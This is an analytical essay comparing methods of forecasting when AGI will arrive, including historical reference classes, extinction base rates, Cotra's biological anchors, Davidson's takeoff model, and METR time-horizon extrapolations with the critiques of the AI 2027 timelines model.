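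*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman's report for Open Philanthropy, fits a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. The curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't take infinite output literally, but thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. The model doesn't fit the industrial revolution or the recent past well. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history.

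An older forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the date partly as a joke, but the curve fitted many centuries of data. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half, as people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children. The curve's fit to past data did not show that the process behind population growth was about to change.

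These models also rest on very little data. Hanson uses two transitions between economic periods, or three if the earlier growth of animal brains counts. Most of the early output figures are rough population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal study of premodern growth, one person who has modelled this history concedes that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to improve on verbal argument. Even a perfect forecast of growth would not be a forecast of AGI, because AGI could arrive but spread slowly, or growth could speed up for some other reason.

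### Technologies that spread over decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their point is mostly about speed, and they don't mean that AI's effects will be small, since they count both earlier technologies as transformative. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

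This class gives no first-trial probability, and it is more relevant to what happens after an invention than to when it arrives. Someone could expect AGI by 2030 and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that it will take decades to change most workplaces. Surveyed researchers expect the full automation of labour much later than high-level machine intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

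Critics think the comparison with past technologies assumes what it needs to prove. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like past technologies, because something quite unlike them could also have gradual effects at first. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscles, people could move to mental work, but it isn't clear what they would move to if machines replaced that too.

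AI could also differ from electricity in how it gets adopted. Electricity spread slowly in part because people had to redesign factories around it, and an electric motor couldn't help with the redesign. An AI system that can do most intellectual work could help with its own adoption, though laws, habits and the time it takes to build things would still slow it down. We can measure how fast organisations adopt AI, so evidence can shift this disagreement more easily than one about how hard AGI was in 1956.

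### Displaced species and the background rate of extinction

People often estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI by comparing it with a more intelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this comparison. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that utopian and dystopian accounts both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

This comparison also gives a range. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, cite the familiar claim that humans have raised extinction rates to between 100 and 1,000 times the natural level. (They think the natural level is lower than the usual benchmark, which would make the multiple larger.) With the benchmark of one extinction per million species per year, those multiples give an average species today a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of dying out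 each year. If AI put humans in the same position, their chance of extinction between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 would be between 0.7% and 7%.

If we use our closest relatives as the comparison instead, the risk looks much higher. Every other human species is extinct, and our ancestors probably drove some of them to extinction. Both comparisons involve a species facing a more intelligent one, but the first suggests that humans would probably survive the century and the second suggests that they would eventually die out. The analogy is also weak because Neanderthals didn't design *Homo sapiens*, test it or decide how many to make, as developers do with AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether that control makes a real difference, and we can't settle that with extinction rates.

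The natural rate of human extinction gives a far lower starting number. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given our species a 10% chance of lasting this long, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 about one chance in a million. The natural rate is therefore very probably below 1 in 14,000 a year and likely below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.09%.

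One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models in which our ancestors had to survive for some time before anyone could study extinction. The limits rose by less than a factor of two, except in models where it was almost impossible for scientific observers to appear early.

None of this tells us much about AI, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude man-made risks from the start. Humans had no AI for almost all of those 200,000 years, so their survival is equally probable whether AI is dangerous or not. Applying the same method to the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop gives evidence only against extinction rates above about 3.3% a year, and a rate just below that would still make extinction by 2100 about 91% likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how quickly a man-made risk can exceed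 the natural rate. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between a third and a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call this kind of reasoning the outside view. The term comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and originally meant setting aside the details of a project and looking at how similar projects turned out. His best-known example is a team writing a school textbook, whose members expected to finish in about two more years but took eight. Around 40% of similar teams had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

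Research on forecasting tournaments also supports starting from base rates, the frequencies with which similar things have happened. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo summarized that research and concluded that people should use the outside view far more than comes naturally. But two years later, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed that people stop using the term. By then, people were also applying it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and worried that the term gave the other methods an undeserved good reputation.

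Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes themselves, and mentions Davidson's four as a case where someone who talked about the outside view turned out to have data. But he argues that a proper reference class needs a fairly large sample and close similarity, and that anything weaker is an analogy. By this standard, mathematical conjectures are a large enough sample but aren't similar enough. The two earlier economic transitions and the fate of the Neanderthals are also analogies.

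Some readers defended the term. One reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view had often made their beliefs more accurate, and that people don't give up words like "truth" just because they are misused. Another agreed that the label had made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called it "very sensible" to adopt a milder rule that people say which method they mean, but still preferred the stronger one.

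Defenders of base rates are right that they have a good record, but that record comes from questions with many similar past cases, such as how long textbooks take to write, so it is weaker support for using them on AGI. Kokotajlo quotes someone who argued that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities). Kokotajlo replied that this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had seen several. The person he quotes still has a point, since detailed models of AGI have no record of success either.

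### Choosing the narrowest class, or weighting several

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the heart patient, that might be people over 80 who had this surgeon. If there have been only three such patients, we have to use a broader class, and the rule doesn't settle whether to drop the age or the surgeon.

AGI forecasts have the same problem. If "reliable statistics" is the main requirement, the rule favours mathematical conjectures, which Davidson considers least relevant. We could instead narrow the class by similarity, but there is more than one way to do that. One class is the goals of AI research, which makes AGI look more likely because researchers have achieved some of them, such as beating the world's best players at chess and Go. Another is inventions that can do nearly all human work, which contains no successes.

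*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital with thousands of patients can test whether age or surgeon predicts survival better, but nobody can run that test on the arrival of AGI because it is a single case.

Weighting several classes makes the forecast less extreme. If Davidson's three readings of the class of scientific goals (1/50, 1/300 and 1/3000) get equal weight in 1956, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the weight on 1/50 from 33% to 19%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Initial weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give 7.1%, and weights of 10%, 30% and 60% give 2.1%. Weighting therefore reduces a 24-fold range to about a threefold one, but only for people who accept roughly these weights, which the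 data on past projects don't determine.

The forecast also depends on when we average. If we give the three readings equal weight but average their first-trial probabilities before doing the calculation, we get about 1/127, and a forecast of 7.8% instead of 4.2%. This is a mistake because it treats the average as a single confident estimate, so the years of failure can't shift weight towards the lower readings. Davidson makes a related point about virtual successes. If AGI closely resembled one class whose members were all about equally hard, we could be confident about its difficulty and should use more virtual successes. If it loosely resembles several classes that differ a lot, we should use fewer, so that each year of failure lowers the estimate by more.

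## Forecasts anchored to the brain and evolution: which inputs decide the date

Comparing AGI with past projects leaves out what AGI would take to build. For systems that learn from data, much of that is computation, which people can measure and price. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) used the brain and evolution to guess how much computation would be enough, then estimated when a developer could afford it. For several years, most discussions of AI timelines started from this forecast.

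Cotra forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning a single trained model, many copies of which would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't the usual definition of AGI, but people usually compare TAI and AGI dates directly. The forecast gives the year in which someone could afford to train such a model. It leaves out any delay in building or using the system, and any route to AGI that needs much less computation.

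### From a brain to a training budget

The unit of computation is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. An anchor is a biological quantity used to guess how many operations training AGI would take, and Cotra used six anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, Cotra's central estimate for the brain, 32 years comes to about 10²⁴ operations, only ten times what GPT-3 took. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this in a guide to the model. The things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and the lower figures would imply that existing systems had a good chance of being transformative, which they weren't. The evolution anchor is the computation done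 by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and gets about 10⁴¹ operations.

The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. They start from a model roughly as powerful as a brain and estimate the cost of training it:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second (about three or four words of reading). Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the estimate for the brain, because 2020 model designs seemed less efficient than brains. H is the effective horizon, roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of such horizons the model must train on. It rises with the model's number of parameters, the values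 that training sets.

To estimate the number of parameters, Cotra notes that typical networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run. She guesses that a transformative model would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people talk and react. These ranges allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she settles on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

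The computation needed for training depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model needs one attempt per parameter. Training then needs about 3 × 10³⁰ operations if each attempt takes one subjective second, about 3 × 10³⁵ if each takes a day, and about 10³⁸ if each takes a year. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible.

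She argues that short horizons are probably enough for a lot of useful work, such as answering customer calls or completing code, because a model can learn most of what it needs from feedback on a few words at a time. Long horizons may be necessary if AGI needs abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Karnofsky explains why this is hard to settle. Writing an essay looks like a long task, but a model that has learned to write a good next sentence might manage it by doing that repeatedly. It isn't clear whether scientific research can be divided into short steps in the same way.

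The last anchor, based on the genome, assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but needs long horizons. This table gives Cotra's medians and weights, along with her forecasts of how fast better algorithms would reduce each requirement:

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
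| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. (Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights on the short and long horizons. The ones here come from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who worked with Cotra's code.)

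### When someone could afford it

The other half of the model forecasts how much computation a developer could buy. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit based on efforts like the Manhattan Project. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold.

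Combining the two halves gives about an 8% chance that the computation is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, since it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would have found other routes. When she shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

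These inputs rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can look up chip prices, developers know what their training runs cost, and researchers can measure how much computation different algorithms need to reach the same test score. Estimates of the brain's computing power come from neuroscience and have a wide margin of error. The tenfold allowance for inefficient designs, the horizon length and the weights on the anchors are judgements that no experiment available in 2020 could have checked.

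### The anchor and the growth rate

Spending, prices and algorithms can be combined into the yearly growth in effective compute (the computation used in training, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms). *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on the forecast in Astral Codex Ten, puts Cotra's expected growth at 3.6-fold a year and Epoch AI's later estimate at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.6-fold a year, though she expected spending to rise faster before then.

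If AGI needs G orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than the largest model of 2020, the wait is G divided by the base-10 logarithm of the growth rate:

| Growth in effective compute | 9 orders needed | 12 orders | 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year | 22 years | 29 years | 36 years |
| 3.6-fold a year | 16 years | 22 years | 27 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years |

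Making the required computation a thousand times larger or smaller shifts the date by about five years at the slower of Alexander's two rates and three at the faster. Switching from the slower rate to the faster closes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude ten years sooner. An error in the anchor would make the same difference only if Cotra had overestimated the required computation about 300,000-fold.

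The growth rate has this much influence because it compounds every year, while the anchor counts only once. But the anchors range over 13 orders of magnitude, a much wider range than estimates of the growth rate cover. Faster growth reduces the effect of the anchor, which is the hardest input to measure. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the lifetime and evolution anchors give dates 23 years apart, and at 10.7-fold the gap is less than 13 years.

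This also qualifies the finding by Sarma and colleagues that modest changes to estimates of biological efficiency shift the date by decades. In this simple version, a tenfold change in the requirement shifts the date by one to two and a half years. Only changes of many orders of magnitude would shift it by decades, unless growth in effective compute has almost stopped.

### Other people's inputs

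Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet alongside her best guess, and other forecasters soon entered their own numbers. Their results show how much the forecast date depends on who chooses the inputs.

Hobbhahn made the most systematic changes. His best guess assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5. It also assumed that a transformative model uses about a third as much computation per second as a brain, while Cotra assumed ten times as much as a brain. He raised the combined weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors from 25% to 34% and cut the weight on the genome and evolution anchors to almost nothing. These changes moved the median from 2052 to 2036. A more aggressive version gave 2032, and a third, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model, gave 2041.

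The smaller model and the faster algorithms probably explain most of the move to 2036, and the new weights explain little of it. If we treat each anchor as a single value and add up the weights from the lowest anchor, the total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor in both Cotra's version and Hobbhahn's best guess. In the aggressive version, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have 56% of the weight, so the weights matter there too.

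This also explains why, as Astral Codex Ten reports, the median barely changes when the strangest anchors are removed. These are the evolution anchor, which critics had mocked in particular, and the lifetime anchor, and they sit at opposite ends of the range. Errors that push the anchors in the same direction don't cancel like this. The allowance for inefficient designs could cause such an error, because it raises the estimates for all three neural network anchors and the genome anchor.

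Hobbhahn also complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values for core variables such as the speed of algorithmic progress. In the simple version above, with a 12-order gap and growth fixed at 3.6-fold a year, AGI is 22 years away and has no chance of arriving in 12. If there is a one-in-four chance that growth is 10.7-fold, there is also a one-in-four chance of AGI in about 12 years. Cotra's model had a wide range of possible requirements, so it gave early dates some probability, but it gave less than 10% to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

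The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model reduced to one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had for decades under Moore's law. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford any computing requirement, even one based on re-running evolution. Nostalgebraist added that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten rejects the claim about Moore's law because AGI seems likely to arrive before chips stop improving, but credits nostalgebraist with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak numbers.

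The measurable inputs alone can move the date by decades. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms with those from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. With the anchors unchanged, the tournament's inputs move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending accounts for the largest part of this shift, because the forecasters expected it to grow very slowly. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was already too low in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 at an estimated cost of $50 million. They couldn't have known this because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, but a few months of news showed that the 2090 date rested on a mistake.

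The forecaster Kokotajlo went through the same spreadsheet, changed each parameter to what seemed right to him, and remembers getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, forecasters should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He said he used models partly to make his intuitions explicit.

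The critic's charge is strongest for the horizon length and the anchor weights, because nobody can show that a convenient choice is wrong. It is much weaker for spending or algorithmic progress, because someone who chose a slow growth rate in 2020 to get a comfortable date would have been proved wrong by 2023. The model also made it easier to see what people who forecast 2030 and people who forecast 2050 disagreed about. One reader of the tournament comparison said that changing only the distribution of required computation could produce a median near 2030, and that a more extreme distribution could push the date back arbitrarily far.

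### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could cause human extinction, rejected the method whatever its inputs and expected AGI sooner, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. He had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He also complained that estimates based on biology put AGI about 30 years away whenever anyone makes them, and Cotra's estimate of 2052 was 32 years away.

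Yudkowsky mainly argues that the amount of computation the brain uses is very weak evidence of how much a machine needs, because the two work so differently. New ideas can also make things possible that were previously impossible at any realistic price. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900 but many people could by 1920, and it would be odd to describe that change as a fall in the cost of flight.

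One of his challenges was about AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He asked whether anyone could have matched it with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times as much computation. The answer is almost certainly no, because the techniques for training deep networks were only just appearing in 2006. But if the computation required halves every three years, the answer should be yes, since ten years of progress would be worth about a tenfold increase in computation.

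This could mean that better algorithms don't work like a multiplier on computation, in which case the method fails, or that they do, but the multiplier grows much faster than Cotra assumed. The evidence since 2020 fits the second reading better. Astral Codex Ten finds that progress has mostly come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, with no new approach that made the old measurements useless. The closest was the arrival in 2024 of models that do much more computation while answering. Yudkowsky's prediction of earlier dates has held up better than his reason for it. But he also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, and that argument doesn't depend on which reading is right.

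Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, defended the report. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the criticism targets assumptions that the report "explicitly does not make" about how people will develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI through one gigantic training run, and that the report's model omits factors that are almost certain to matter. He compares the model unfavourably with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature.

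He found the model useful for ruling out extreme opinions. He expected that by 2060 developers would be able to afford almost any training run that seemed necessary, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance of its arrival at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036, he had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50%.

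Of Karnofsky's two limits, only the lower one has held up. The median Metaculus forecast in early 2026 was about 2033, which put a typical forecaster there outside his range, though the site's criteria are easier to meet than his. He set the upper limit partly because he expected the computation for long-horizon training to still be far out of reach in 2036, and that expectation depended on the growth rate. Using a model only to set limits protects a forecaster from the factors it leaves out, but errors in the model's numbers can still make the limits wrong.

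### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra's model assumes that progress happens at a fixed pace. In 2023 Davidson replaced the fixed pace with two feedback loops. In the first, research spending grows as AI becomes more valuable, and that spending drives progress in chips and algorithms. In the second, AI systems take over part of that research before they can do all of it.

The second loop depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than partial automation. In Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them. He interpolates between the two, so research speeds up gradually as more of it is automated. The loops brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

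Davidson's median for the total requirement, 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, is still a judgement, and it affects the speed of the transition as well as its date. With that median, he put the chance of going from 20% to full automation in under a year at about 25%. With a median of 10³¹, the chance rises to about 40%, because if the requirement is lower, AI reaches these levels of automation while there are still many more chips to buy and easy improvements to make.

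*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes several tests that Epoch AI published with its code for the model. One ranks the parameters by importance, but Epoch AI calls this analysis "superficial" and recommends a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 draws instead. Epoch AI also ran a second version of the Monte Carlo analysis, changing only the distribution of required computation. It makes the most sense to single out this input because forecasters disagree about it by many orders of magnitude and can't look it up.

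### How the forecast went wrong

In 2025 John Crox, a writer on AI forecasting, compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's figures implied about 12-fold. (The 10.7 in Alexander's account comes from slightly different estimates of the same trends.) Crox also lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. He guessed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more computation they would need to do all of them.

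| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth, original requirement | Late 2034 |
| Original growth, lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

After allowing for slower growth later in the decade and averaging several scenarios, Crox arrived at 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this date to Epoch AI's measurements, but those alone move the model's date only to late 2034, about half of the correction. The other half comes from the 2.5% figure, a judgement about what AI could do in 2024. Crox admits that this figure is hard to support with data and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

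The error in the growth rate is easier to measure. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but she left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. By far the largest error was in algorithmic progress, which according to Alexander's comparison was 30% a year in the forecasts and 200% in reality. Epoch AI likewise estimates that new techniques and better data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. In the 12-order example, correcting this input alone shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, and correcting everything else as well shortens it only to 12.

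Cotra based her figure mainly on OpenAI's results for an image-recognition test, which Davidson also used. The 44-fold improvement means the computation needed halved about every 16 months, or efficiency rose by 72% a year. She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on that test, whereas progress on transformative AI would be less direct and might require advances in several areas at once.

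Both steps made the estimate too low. The test was an easy task by the standards of 2020, and later research found that efficiency can improve about ten times faster on hard tasks, where more improvements are still available. By 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had found a halving time of about nine months even for image recognition. Cotra's adjustment then lowered the estimate further, and accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap between her estimate and the true figure on a logarithmic scale.

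Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to change her numbers. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. A formal sensitivity analysis that varied the rate of algorithmic progress over a realistic range might have shown that this rate deserved more attention than the estimate of how many nematodes lived in the ancient oceans.

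The largest demonstrated error was therefore in the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers measured within a few years. This rate is harder to measure than the price of a chip, because algorithms improve at different rates on different tasks and some improvements only help large models. But forecasters who had disagreed about it in 2020 had much less room to disagree by 2025. The amount of computation that AGI needs is still unknown. Nobody can check it directly until someone builds AGI, and even then we would learn only that the amount used was enough.

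That unknown will matter more if growth slows. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027, and Crox thinks spending can't keep rising at its recent pace much beyond 2030. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level in 2020 until 2030, and 2.6-fold a year after that, it will reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2033 and the long-horizon anchor in about 2041. Without the slowdown, it would reach them in about 2031 and 2035.

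## Forecasts that extend capability trends: data against curve shape

Forecasters can measure what AI systems already do and extend the trend, instead of estimating how much computation AGI needs. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and several well-known forecasts of when AI will automate programming now rely on it. Horizons have grown quickly since then, but forecasters have to extend the trend to tasks far longer than any METR has tested, and the assumed shape of the curve can change the forecast date by many years.

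### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it, or a researcher's estimate if there are no such times. An AI system attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

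P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a fifth of the 50% horizon when β is 0.86.

In March 2026 METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best system it had measured, at about 12 hours. As METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations, a horizon describes an amount of human labour, not how long the system can work alone, and many people overstate its precision. METR also estimates in the note that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

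### From a horizon to a date

A forecast needs a starting horizon H₀, a doubling time T, a shape for the curve and a guess at the horizon at which AI could do all coding. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Alternatively, each doubling might take less time than the one before, by some fraction a. The first n doublings then take

T + T(1 − a) + … + T(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)/a

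However large n gets, this total stays below T/a. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into ten times the first doubling time. The curve is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2/ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when a is 10%), so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T/a.

Both shapes appear in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which this research group published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The model forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. At its median settings, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while another, Eli Lifland,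 thought it would need ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the two curves reach these horizons after the following times:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 8.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 3.75 years |

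On the exponential curve, the forecast date depends heavily on which forecaster is right about the horizon needed. On the accelerating curve, requiring a horizon of 1,000 years instead of a month and a half delays the date by only one year. The full model makes all these dates earlier because it also assumes that AI will speed up AI research.

### Changing the starting horizon a millionfold

Peter Johnson, a reader who ran the model's code, changed the starting horizon from four hours to 15 milliseconds. The forecast hardly changed among the runs with accelerating growth.

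With a requirement of ten years and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the formula for the accelerating curve gives 33 months from a starting point of four hours and 44 months from 15 milliseconds. A millionfold difference in the length of task AI can do today changes the date by 11 months, compared with more than seven years on the exponential curve.

Lifland first replied that the medians for the whole model, which includes exponential runs, ranged from 2027 to 2035 in such tests, so the starting horizon did matter. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. The authors eventually answered that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a system with a horizon of 15 milliseconds should have a much longer doubling time than one with a horizon of four hours.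 By that rule, starting from 15 milliseconds would delay the forecast by about 27 years.

This is a reasonable repair, but the forecast still depends on the doubling time and the rate of acceleration. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after seven and a half years. If each takes 20% less, it does so in less than two years. The original model set the reduction per doubling at 10%, with no uncertainty.

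### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve, which had over 40% of the weight and, according to titotal, almost no justification. One of the authors' arguments for the curve was that AI companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, that would make recent progress look faster than it was.

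The curves labelled "exponential" also accelerated, because every run assumed that AI would contribute more and more to research. When titotal ran this assumption backwards, it implied that AI research was moving 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the authors had estimated that AI tools sped up research by 3% to 30%. In a second version of the model, the authors described fitting a curve to scores on the RE-Bench benchmark, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

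titotal then drew six curves that could all claim to fit METR's data, given a plausible story about which points to trust, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
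| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves put full coding automation too early, since in August 2026 the model's developers still expected it to lie ahead. The other curves give dates that are years apart, and not all of them reach full automation.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several errors. The most important was a bug in how the code filled in AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. At the halfway point, the code had AI making research 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87 times. Fixing this bug alone delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections and improvements together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version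 of the model that extends time horizons, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The authors also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose. A graph they had shared widely did not come from the model, and a bug had distorted its curve. But they noted that the incorrect curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical run, so the correct curve would have made new results look like stronger support for their forecast.

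They stood by acceleration and decided that it deserved more than the 45% weight they had given it. They argued that because METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it, an AI that beats people at every task should have an infinite horizon. The horizon can only become infinite at a finite amount of effective compute if it eventually grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

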